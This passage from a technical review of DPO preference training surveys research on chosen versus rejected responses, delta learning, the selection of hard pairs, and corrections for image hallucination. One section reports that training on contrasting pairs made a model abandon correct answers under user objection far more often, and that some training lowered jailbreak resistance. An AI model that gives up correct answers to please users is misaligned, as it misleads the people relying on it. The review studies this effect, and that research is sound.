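To test their theory, Pan and colleagues took five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned but not preference-trained, on pairs of these responses, varying either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other fixed. The table shows the results on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. AlpacaEval 2 is the percentage of answers that a language-model judge prefers to a baseline model's, corrected for length, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

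| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | | 12.7 | 62.1 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 |

Changing the chosen response moves the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for changing the rejected one. On MMLU the effects are much closer, at 3.4 and 2.3 points. Both scores rise steadily as the rejected responses get worse, though scores on a second, smaller set of prompts showed no consistent trend.

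Better chosen responses also widen the quality gap, so the researchers built further datasets to separate the two effects. Raising the chosen quality while holding the gap about constant added 7.1 and 8.7 points on AlpacaEval in two comparisons, whereas widening the gap with identical chosen responses added only 0.8 and 1.4. This is the strongest evidence for their position. It is compatible with Cho and colleagues' argument that the rejected term can dominate DPO's updates, because that term can change the probabilities a great deal even if the quality of the rejected text has little effect on benchmark scores.

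Pan and colleagues also examined an online version of DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are fresh on-policy responses. The gradient of the log-probability averages to exactly zero over a model's own samples, because the probabilities sum to 1. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight near one half, so the rejected terms roughly cancel, leaving ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a pull towards the reference model. The experimental results were consistent with this analysis. On UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods had similar AlpacaEval scores, 37.6 for online DPO and 35.8 for fine-tuning.

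However, the gradients cancel only when the sample of on-policy responses is unfiltered. A targeted dataset keeps only the responses that show the failure, and their gradients do not average to zero. The quality tiers have a similar limitation, since a single score measures how bad a response is without identifying what is wrong with it. The experiments show that making rejected responses worse in general has little effect, but they do not test rejected responses chosen to match the model's own faults.

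### Learning from the quality gap

The delta learning hypothesis is named for the "delta", or quality gap, between two responses. According to the hypothesis, some pairs can improve a model beyond the level of the chosen response, even when fine-tuning on that response would not help the model or would make it worse.

Geng and colleagues first tested this by counting the bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word a new heading. After DPO on pairs where both responses had three headings, the average was 6.1, and after DPO on pairs that preferred two headings to three, it was 1.1.

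Pan and colleagues' formula allows a model to produce much better responses than the chosen ones, although they consider this unreasonable to expect. Suppose the number of headings follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean of 3 for the chosen responses, 2 for the rejected ones and 5.9 for the reference model. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ then grows by a factor of 1.5 with each extra heading. With $\beta$ at 1, the optimal model averages 8.85 headings, nearly three times as many as the chosen responses. This result also shows the danger of learning from a direction alone, since the pairs don't indicate how many headings are too many.

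The main comparison started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model Pan and colleagues used. Its developers had built their preference data from the responses of strong models, with GPT-4o as judge, at an annotation cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

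| Model or training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, before DPO | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, source of the chosen responses | 57.5 |
| After DPO on 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| After DPO on the original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 |
| After DPO on 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |

The last two rows are the most striking because the model in training improved even though the chosen responses came from a model more than 11 points weaker. The gain was smaller, though, so the quality of the chosen responses still mattered.

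The researchers paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible ways to measure the effect of the gap itself. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Performance after DPO rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also added little once they came from a model about as good as the one being trained.

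That conflicts with the large effect of chosen quality in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement, because Pan and colleagues' headline gains come from AlpacaEval alone, while Geng and colleagues average it with ten other tests. In the comparison where higher-quality chosen responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval, they added 3.0 on MMLU and 0.7 on school mathematics.

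Preferring a stronger model's responses to a weaker one's does not always improve the model being trained. Training on pairs that preferred the 72-billion-parameter Qwen to the 32- or 14-billion one made the model worse. The likelihood of both responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making good behaviour less likely, since even the rejected responses were far better than the model could write. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that pairs preferring a 7-billion-parameter search model to the 3-billion version lowered Qwen3-8B's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points.

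A proof for a much simpler model suggests what separates useful gaps from useless ones. In logistic regression, each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true direction. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of that angle for the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. Training the student to prefer the first teacher's labels moves it along the difference between the two teachers, and a small enough step improves it if

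$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,s$$

where $s$ measures how far the teachers' difference lines up with the student's existing errors. The left side is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, even if both teachers are worse than the student. In a space with many dimensions, random errors rarely line up, so $s$ is usually small. For an 80% accurate student with teachers at 70% and 60%, at least nine out of ten random teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But the errors of real language models are not random, and models from one family may share many of them.

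### Later tests of delta learning

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes the same contrast in a full training pipeline. Fine-tuning on responses from Qwen3-32B lowered the starting model's score on every task in the evaluation. Pairing the same responses with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B and training with DPO brought strong gains in mathematics and code, so the gains depended on the rejected responses.

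*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to step-by-step reasoning. The rejected solutions all came from the same 3-billion-parameter model, while the chosen ones came from steadily stronger models. As those models got stronger, scores in science and code rose, but scores in mathematics, the subject of the training data, hardly changed. This cannot settle the dispute with Pan and colleagues, because using a stronger model for the chosen solutions raises both their quality and the gap in quality between them and the rejected ones.

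In a more informative experiment, Lee and colleagues took all solutions from one model and built pairs with every combination of right and wrong final answers. The starting model scored about 71.1% in mathematics, and all four combinations raised this to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even the one in which wrong solutions were preferred to correct ones. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the answer. Some of the gain may also come from DPO on mathematical text regardless of the labels, which random labels could have tested.

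On science questions, the correctness of the rejected solution affected scores more than the correctness of the chosen one. Pairs with an incorrect rejected solution led to scores of 57.26% and 57.09%, against 56.72% and 56.63% for pairs with a correct one. Whether the chosen solution was correct changed the score by less than 0.2 points. These differences are tiny, but they conflict with the view that the chosen response always matters more.

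The most direct challenge to delta learning comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took an existing dataset built with many models and a judge, kept its prompts, and made new versions in which the responses came from a single pair of models, one larger and one smaller. For OLMo2-1B, the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models also gained less from single-pair data than from the original.

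Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in habits as well as quality. If one model shows a feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the other in a share $p_r$, then guessing the chosen response from that feature alone succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

When bullet points appear in 70% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones, guessing which response was chosen from bullet points alone is right 70% of the time. Scaling up the dataset with more pairs from the same two models does not weaken this shortcut. In one dataset, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. For another pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated chosen from rejected solutions to mathematics problems.

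Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models in that test, but the results stayed well below those from the judged data. The shortcut is therefore probably only part of the problem. It may also explain some of the conflict with the results of Geng and colleagues, whose chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones and so did not simply reward length.

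### What else the gap carries

The difference between chosen and rejected responses can transfer a trait that no single pair shows. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Olmo 3's fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model did so about 12% of the time. After DPO with Qwen3-32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected, the rate was 35%. Reversing the labels on the same texts gave a rate of 0.6%. The larger Qwen model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, yet the researchers found no example of this behaviour in the training data.

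Across 15 student models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This fits the $\pi_w/\pi_l$ formula, in which the optimum depends on how much more common a behaviour is in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the rejected responses contributed to the fault even though none of them displayed it.

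Geng and colleagues may have seen the same effect in their safety tests. Training on their best dataset lowered average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 90.1% to 74.7%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen, which wrote the chosen responses, is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion one, so the chosen responses came from the weaker model on this measure. The prompts may also have contributed, because training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered resistance to 79.1%.

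A developer who relies on a general quality gap between two sources risks teaching the model every other difference between them as well. A corrected pair avoids most of this risk because its two responses share an author, a style and nearly all their words, but responses this similar produce gradients that cancel each other.

### The case for negative signals

Cheng starts from a contrast between two questions. Asking which response is better calls for a judgement on accuracy, tone, length and much else, and the right balance depends on who is asking and why. No finite set of comparisons can pin that balance down. Asking what is wrong with a response, on Cheng's account, calls only for a check against prohibitions with four properties:

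- They are discrete, so each one either applies or does not.
- They are independent of one another.
- They are verifiable without a full account of what people want.
- They are stable, so a factual error does not become true in another context.

If there are finitely many behaviors to prohibit, developers could in principle list them all. Each new prohibition would shrink the set of permitted responses until almost anything left was acceptable.

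Cheng offers no experiments, and the premises remain untested as general claims about alignment. They are plausible for arithmetic errors and broken formats, but less so for safety, where the same chemical fact may be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. Even when a rule is stable, a model may not learn it from the training examples. "Do not name absent objects" holds for every photograph, but a model given only rejected captions may learn to avoid the word "frisbee" instead.

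Each prohibition logically shrinks the set of permitted responses, but this does not necessarily happen in a neural network, where every update changes weights that all responses share. When Razin and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals, refusal rates fell. A model that never answers would also satisfy every prohibition. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences, and would reserve negative constraints for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

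The paper makes the testable prediction that more capable models should write shorter, denser responses and be less sycophantic. Cheng supports the claim about shorter, denser responses only with informal observations. The claim about sycophancy already looks doubtful, since Blank and colleagues found that larger and more capable models often give in to users more.

The best evidence that the rejected response matters more supports one implication of that view, that training on negatives alone can work. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) penalised wrong solutions and ignored correct ones. In many cases this matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that use both. The training moved probability from wrong answers to alternatives that were already plausible under the model.

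The result then depends on what those alternatives are. In the three-answer example, removing the near miss from the reference model and redistributing its probability proportionally among the others raises the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.91. If the model had started with 0.05 on the correct answer and 0.50 on nonsense, the same step would put 0.91 on nonsense. Similarly, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that negative-only and positive-only training were about equally effective when the model was already suited to the task, but on logic problems where the model lacked expertise, negative-only training brought minimal gains and positive examples worked better. Training on negatives alone is therefore more likely to help a captioner that can usually describe the dog but sometimes invents a frisbee than one that cannot recognise a dog.

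## Hard and easy pairs in general-purpose datasets

A generic dataset such as UltraFeedback contains both hard and easy negatives, so researchers can compare them by training on different subsets. Most of the evidence suggests that a small subset can work better than the whole dataset, so more data is not always better. But most of it does not suggest that the hard pairs are the better subset, a result that would favour building hard negatives on purpose. The studies also measure difficulty in three ways, which pick out different pairs.

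### Three measures of difficulty

One way to measure a pair's difficulty is by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings, where a smaller gap means a harder pair. If a judge gives the chosen response 4.5 out of 5 and the rejected one 4.25, another judge might well reverse the order. The ratings come from outside the model, so the pair counts as equally difficult for every model.

Another measure of a pair's difficulty is its validation loss. Researchers train a model with DPO on half of the dataset and compute its DPO loss on each pair in the other half. A high loss on a pair means that what the model learned from the training pairs did not generalize to it.

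A small margin means the model itself barely separates the two responses. Every margin is zero before training, so researchers either train a model briefly first or use a substitute, such as each response's average log-probability per token.

Validation loss also depends on a margin, but its sign matters, so a pair the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin counts as harder than one it barely separates.

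These measures often give different results. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation on UltraFeedback between a reward model's quality gaps and the margins of a small, briefly trained model. The reward model strongly preferred the rejected response in some pairs that had large positive margins under the small model. Similarity between the two responses is also an unreliable sign of difficulty. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between the responses in each pair with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, and found that the two responses tended to be closer together when their rating gap was wider.

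### Removing the pairs with high validation loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) make the main case against hard pairs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They first checked that difficulty is a stable property. For 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, they recorded the training step after which a model reliably favoured the chosen response. Four models learned the pairs in much the same order across 40 runs with different samples of training data. Validation loss takes less compute to measure and gave almost the same ranking, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

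They then trained fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two datasets, UltraFeedback and a cleaner collection of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. They trained each model in three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to difficult, and on only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of the Argilla set. With both datasets, every model did better when trained on only the easier pairs. On UltraFeedback, training on the difficult pairs lowered the overall win rate by 9.4 points. Sorting the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving the difficult ones out.

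Wrong labels are an obvious possible explanation for the drop. To test this, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of the Argilla pairs and trained Mistral again, but the drop remained. This rules out labels that are mostly reversed, but the labels could still be close to random, because flipping a set that is half wrong leaves it half wrong. The researchers also flipped only the UltraFeedback labels that contradicted a reward model's ranking, which raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score by just 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. Changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into the sorted data did not help either.

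The researchers' explanation is that the difficult pairs exceed the model's ability. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla data, with ten runs each, and estimated how much of the sorted data gave the best result. The best share was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion one. These figures are the peaks of curves fitted to results on one small dataset, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But it makes sense that the best share rises with model size, so a pair worth dropping for a small model may be worth keeping for a larger one.

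Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, in order of difficulty. Pang and colleagues later re-evaluated it with a different judge, GPT-4.1. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent, with and without length correction. The judges differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Evaluation and model | DPO, corrected | Selective DPO, corrected | DPO, raw | Selective DPO, raw |
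|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Mistral 7B | 15.1 | 27.1 | 12.5 | 28.9 |
| Original, Llama 3 8B | 18.2 | 24.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| Later, Mistral 7B | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Later, Llama 3 8B | 9.4 | 8.9 | 16.8 | 30.4 |

In the later evaluation, the gain for Llama disappears once the score corrects for length. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer responses, so part of its advantage may come from length.

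The filter also removes useful pairs. On school mathematics (GSM8K), Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Many of the difficult pairs were about mathematics, and keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Some of the loss occurred because the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test did not accept.

The method doesn't save much money either. It requires a label for every pair before it can discard any, and it ranks the pairs with six extra models, each trained on half of the data. Together, these models take as much training as three full runs, in addition to the final one.

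### Clear, unclear and reversed pairs

Deng and colleagues also favour easy pairs, but for a different reason. Their theoretical argument is that random errors in the labels weaken what a model learns, and that an error is less likely to reverse a pair with a wide gap. Any one judge can be wrong, so their method, BeeS, combines two sources: a reward model's quality gap and the margin of a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. It converts each into a probability that the label is correct, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and combines them as

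$$P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If both sources give 0.9, the result is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the result is 0.5, and the pair drops down the ranking.

Training on the top 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the dataset, beat training on all of them by 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The smallest gains depend on the metric. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the raw win rate rose by 2.9 points but the length-corrected win rate rose by only 0.2.

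A smaller experiment shows which pairs make the trained model worse. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on separate sets of 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They chose pairs where the preference of either the reward model or the small model clearly matched the label, was close to neutral, or most strongly contradicted the label. The scores are percentage win rates on the first version of AlpacaEval, which has a weaker baseline.

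| Source of the selection | Agrees | Indifferent | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's quality gap | 91.2 | 73.3 | 25.8 |
| Small model's margin | 89.8 | 77.1 | 37.0 |

A random sample of 2,000 pairs gave 82.9, and the full dataset gave 81.0. The unclear pairs were therefore worse than a random sample, but the pairs with disputed labels were far worse. The training loss fell as fast on the disputed pairs as on the clear ones, so the model learned from them easily, but training on them made its responses worse.

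That complicates the claim that difficult pairs exceed the model's ability, because a pair on which a trained model disagrees with the label also has a high validation loss. The two findings are compatible if a few labels are reversed and many more are unclear. The 2,000 most disputed pairs make up about 3% of UltraFeedback, but the flipping test changed 40% of the labels in its dataset, so the errors it introduced could have hidden any benefit from correcting a few reversed labels.

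Deng and colleagues also selected 6,000 hard pairs, whose two responses scored almost the same on a measure of how well each fits its prompt. This subset lost to the full dataset in three of four comparisons. It won when Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on its own responses, scoring 34.95% against 32.31% for the full set. BeeS still did better, at 36.36%, but the result suggests that hard pairs are more useful when the rejected responses are on-policy.

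### Pairs that are clear to a judge but not to the model

A pair can be easy by one measure and hard by another. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, argue that the best pairs have a wide quality gap that the model does not yet reflect. They call their measure alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = |r_w - r_l| - |\hat r_w - \hat r_l|$$

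Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit scores of the model being trained, each a constant times the response's average log-probability per token. If the reward model's scores differ by 5 and the implicit scores differ by 1, the pair has a potential of 4. If the implicit scores also differ by 5, the potential is zero, even if a judge would see a clear difference between the responses.

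The second pair of absolute value signs protects against bad labels. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the language model favoured the right one by 5.5. Without the absolute value, the potential would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, almost seven times the average for that version of the measure. With it, the potential is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But the same rule would reject a pair in which the reward model is right and the language model is confidently wrong, and such a pair may reflect a persistent failure.

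Huang and colleagues selected the 40% of pairs with the highest potential, about 24,000, from a fixed dataset. Training on these pairs instead of a random 40% raised length-corrected AlpacaEval scores by 2.5 and 6.2 points for the two models tested. In another experiment, a Gemma model trained on 30,000 selected pairs beat one trained on about 60,000 pairs built from all the UltraFeedback prompts. The lead was 2.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.4 on Arena-Hard, another test in which a language model judges the answers. However, the 30,000 pairs came from a pool that also contained new prompts written by the model itself, so some of the gain may come from those prompts and not from the selection.

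BeeS selects pairs with large margins and alignment potential selects pairs with small ones, yet both work. The two margins probably measure different things. BeeS computes its margin with a model that has already had some preference training, so a large positive value is further evidence that the label is right. Alignment potential uses the model before preference training on that data, so a large value means there is little left to learn. Both methods also require a wide quality gap, so their results are good evidence that clear labels help but much weaker evidence that small margins do.

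### Why the worst of many samples makes a poor negative

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that pairing the best and worst of many sampled responses, which gives a clear difference, stops working as the number of samples grows. They sampled 200 on-policy responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and picked out seven: the best, the worst, the average, and those one and two standard deviations above and below the average. They tested all 21 pairings of these on four models. Training usually worked best when the rejected response was the one two standard deviations below the average.

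They repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the table, the chosen response is always the best of the 400.

| Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) |
|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 |
| Two standard deviations below average | 49.1 |
| One standard deviation below average | 48.3 |
| Average | 48.2 |
| One standard deviation above average | 42.3 |
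| Two standard deviations above average | 28.4 |

The choice of rejected response matters little in the middle of the quality range, where three quite different responses give scores within a point of one another. Performance drops at both ends, most steeply when the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one. In that case the training loss hardly changed, at least in the version with 200 samples.

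The worst response fails for a different reason, which is that it is an extreme outlier. Xiao and colleagues point out that the minimum of $n$ samples from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations below the average, or about 3.5 for 400 samples. The model quickly separates such a response from the best one, after which the loss flattens and the model learns little more from the pair. Best-against-worst pairs reached the lowest training loss, but the win rate fell from 46.9% with 20 samples to 42.0% with 400, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to outliers. Their derivation makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss in place of the model's own margin. The explanation is consistent with how DPO treats easy negatives, whose weight fades soon after training begins.

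A simple fix is to use the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. With this rule, performance generally improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200. The rule also explains why using the worst response as the rejected one worked well for Pan and colleagues, who had only five to choose from.

### Supervised fine-tuning on the difficult pairs

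Pang and colleagues accept that difficult pairs harm DPO but object to throwing them away. They call a pair difficult when the dataset's own ratings of its two responses are close, which takes almost no compute to check. When they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs at a time, the results got worse as the rating gap narrowed.

Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with wider gaps. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, training the model to imitate the chosen response and ignoring the rejected one. For Llama, MixDPO's length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO and 8.9% for Selective DPO. Adding the fine-tuning stage clearly improved the length-corrected score over stopping after DPO and discarding the difficult pairs, so those pairs did contain something useful.

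The benefit depends on the threshold and the benchmark. With a threshold of 1, which sends 18,653 pairs to fine-tuning, the score fell to 6.5%. With 30,653 pairs, it fell to 3.8%, close to the model's starting score. Fine-tuning on all the chosen responses, without DPO, gave 0.3%. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored 16.6% with Llama, compared with 20.4% for ordinary DPO.

In the same experiments, filtering pairs by CHES score, a measure of similarity, did not help, though it protected refusals in Razin and colleagues' tests. Keeping 90% of the pairs gave 8.1% and keeping half gave 6.2%, both below ordinary DPO. A filter that works on pairs of near-identical refusals may therefore remove useful data from a general collection.

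MixDPO is a good argument for keeping the chosen response from a difficult pair. It doesn't support using hard negatives, because the stage that brings the benefit doesn't use the rejected responses. Another test by Pang and colleagues suggests that good responses alone are not enough for DPO. They trained Llama on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had identical ratings. The model ended up slightly below its starting score whether both responses were good or both were bad, which agrees with delta learning.

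### A filtered safety dataset

Of these studies, *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) comes closest to testing targeted data. It compares 63,094 original pairs from a safety dataset with a filtered set of 5,406, in which every pair has one safe and one unsafe response. DPO produced a safer model with the filtered set than with the full original set. The filtered pairs also did better when both sets were the same size. More data still helped within each set, so the filtered set's advantage did not come from being smaller. Guan and colleagues ran each setting with more than 200 pairs only once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

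After filtering, every rejected response showed the failure that the researchers wanted to remove, and every label reflected a clear difference in safety. Either change could explain the result. The remaining rejected responses were not necessarily hard negatives, because the filter did not account for how likely the model was to produce them.

### What hard pairs in generic data leave open

A pair can be naturally hard because its two responses are equally good, its label is wrong, or it requires knowledge that the model lacks. Averages over thousands of such pairs mix these cases together. For the pair with the invented frisbee, the error is known in advance, and anyone can confirm it by looking at the photograph. This pair has a wide quality gap and a small margin, so it is the kind that ranks highly on alignment potential, and the evidence against pairs with small quality gaps does not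 apply to it.

High validation loss is a less reliable warning for such pairs because it depends on whether a model can learn to rank a pair from the rest of the dataset. If UltraFeedback contained only a few pairs about invented objects, the other pairs would teach the model little about them, and a frisbee pair might well have a high loss. Selective DPO would then discard it because few other pairs teach the same thing. In a dataset with thousands of pairs about invented objects, the same pair could have a low loss and be kept. DA-DPO, a method for vision-language models, does the opposite and gives hard pairs more weight.

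AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure the general quality of answers, so they could easily fail to show that a model has stopped hallucinating objects such as frisbees. They could also fail to show the harm from discarding the pairs that would have taught it to stop. Similarly, Selective DPO improved Mistral's conversation while its mathematics score fell by half.

When one response in a pair contains a known error, the label is clear, but the pair may still be too hard for a small model that cannot identify the objects in the photograph.

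## Wrong answers as negatives for image hallucination

The invented frisbee is a hallucination, a description of something the picture does not show. Vision-language models also hallucinate colours, numbers, positions and actions. For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to check answers to 146 prompts about images. They found hallucinations in 45.9% of answers from GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, and in 61% to 83% of answers from each of seven open models.

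Many of these errors reflect which objects usually appear together. LLaVA-1.5, an open model often used in this research, wrongly mentioned typical living-room objects, such as chairs and remote controls, at a rate of 41.8% in pictures of living rooms, compared with 25.2% across all the test pictures. Such answers are good candidates for targeted negatives because the model is likely to produce them.

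### Counting errors and omissions

To score a description, researchers usually compare the objects it mentions with a list that annotators made for the picture. This gives two rates:

$$\text{per response}=\frac{\text{responses that mention an absent object}}{\text{all responses}},\qquad \text{per object}=\frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

Suppose a picture contains a dog, a ball, a fence and a tree, and the caption mentions the dog, the ball and a frisbee. The caption counts as one hallucinated response, and one of its three mentions is wrong. The caption "A dog" would score zero on both hallucination rates but leave out three of the four objects. Coverage, the share of listed objects that the description mentions, is 50% for the first caption and 25% for the second.

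The per-response rate depends heavily on length. If each mention is wrong with probability $h$, independently of the others, then a response with $n$ mentions contains at least one error with probability $1-(1-h)^n$. If $h$ is 5%, this probability is 46% for twelve mentions and 19% for four. A model could cut its per-response rate by more than half by mentioning fewer objects, without becoming more accurate. The per-object rate is less sensitive to length, but it can also fall if the model stops mentioning the objects it identifies with the least confidence.

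Some benchmarks use yes-or-no questions instead, such as "Is there a frisbee in the picture?" These questions avoid the problem of length but do not test how the model describes a picture in its own words.

### Corrected segments in RLHF-V

For RLHF-V, annotators rewrote the faulty segments of answers from Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. The original answer became the rejected response and the corrected version became the chosen one. The dataset had about 1,400 pairs, and answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections involved objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

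The researchers then changed DPO so that the corrected segments counted for more. In place of the plain log-probability of a response, they used a weighted average over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unchanged}}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{corrected}}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. Dividing by $N$ keeps longer answers from scoring higher. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 5. If 8 of an answer's 64 tokens are corrected, they make up 12.5% of the answer but carry 40/96, or about 42%, of the weight.

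The table shows what percentage of the 146 answers contained hallucinations. Before preference training, the researchers also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a dataset of short human-written answers about pictures.

| Training | Object errors | All kinds of error |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin before training | 33.6 | 74.7 |
| Fine-tuning on VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary DPO on the corrections | 21.9 | 57.5 |
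| Fine-tuning, then weighted DPO on the corrections | 21.9 | 55.5 |

The paper's headline result, a 34.8% cut in hallucination, is for object errors, and the corrections account for all of that improvement. Across all error types, half of the improvement came from the VQAv2 fine-tuning.

The segment weighting contributed little. It made no difference to object errors, and its two-point gain on errors of all kinds amounts to about three answers. One likely reason is that ordinary DPO already concentrates on the corrections to some extent, because the words both answers share before the first correction cancel out.

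On Object HalBench, which tests detailed descriptions of 300 images, the per-response hallucination rate fell from 50.5% to 12.2% and the per-object rate from 24.5% to 7.5%. The model may also have described less, but Yu and colleagues did not measure how much of each image the descriptions covered. GPT-4's rating of how informative the answers were rose from 33.4 to 40.0 on a different set of questions, though a score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3.

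To compare corrections with ordinary rankings, the researchers replaced their data with 2,200 pairs from LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier project whose annotators had ranked whole answers. 200 corrected pairs lowered the hallucination rate to about the same level as the 2,200 ranked pairs did. The rate and the number of hallucinated segments kept falling quickly as the corrected data grew to 1,400 pairs, so the gains from adding data had not yet levelled off.

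This elevenfold saving can't be attributed to any single feature. The two answers in a corrected pair differ in only a few segments and come from the model being trained, while the ranked answers differ in many ways and come from elsewhere. The two datasets probably also contain different mixes of errors. Segment weighting is possible only with the corrected pairs, because nobody marked the faulty segments in the ranked ones. Since both datasets are about hallucination, the comparison is better evidence for the benefit of precise labels than for the benefit of targeting one failure instead of using general data.

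Better answers alone may not fix the problem. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long image descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but its rate of object errors rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. They attribute the rise to the model learning to write in more detail than it could see.

### Three ways to provoke a hallucination

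Correcting answers by hand is slow. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses good descriptions from existing datasets as the chosen responses and induces LLaVA-1.5 to generate the rejected ones. Its method, HDPO, targets three suspected causes of hallucination.

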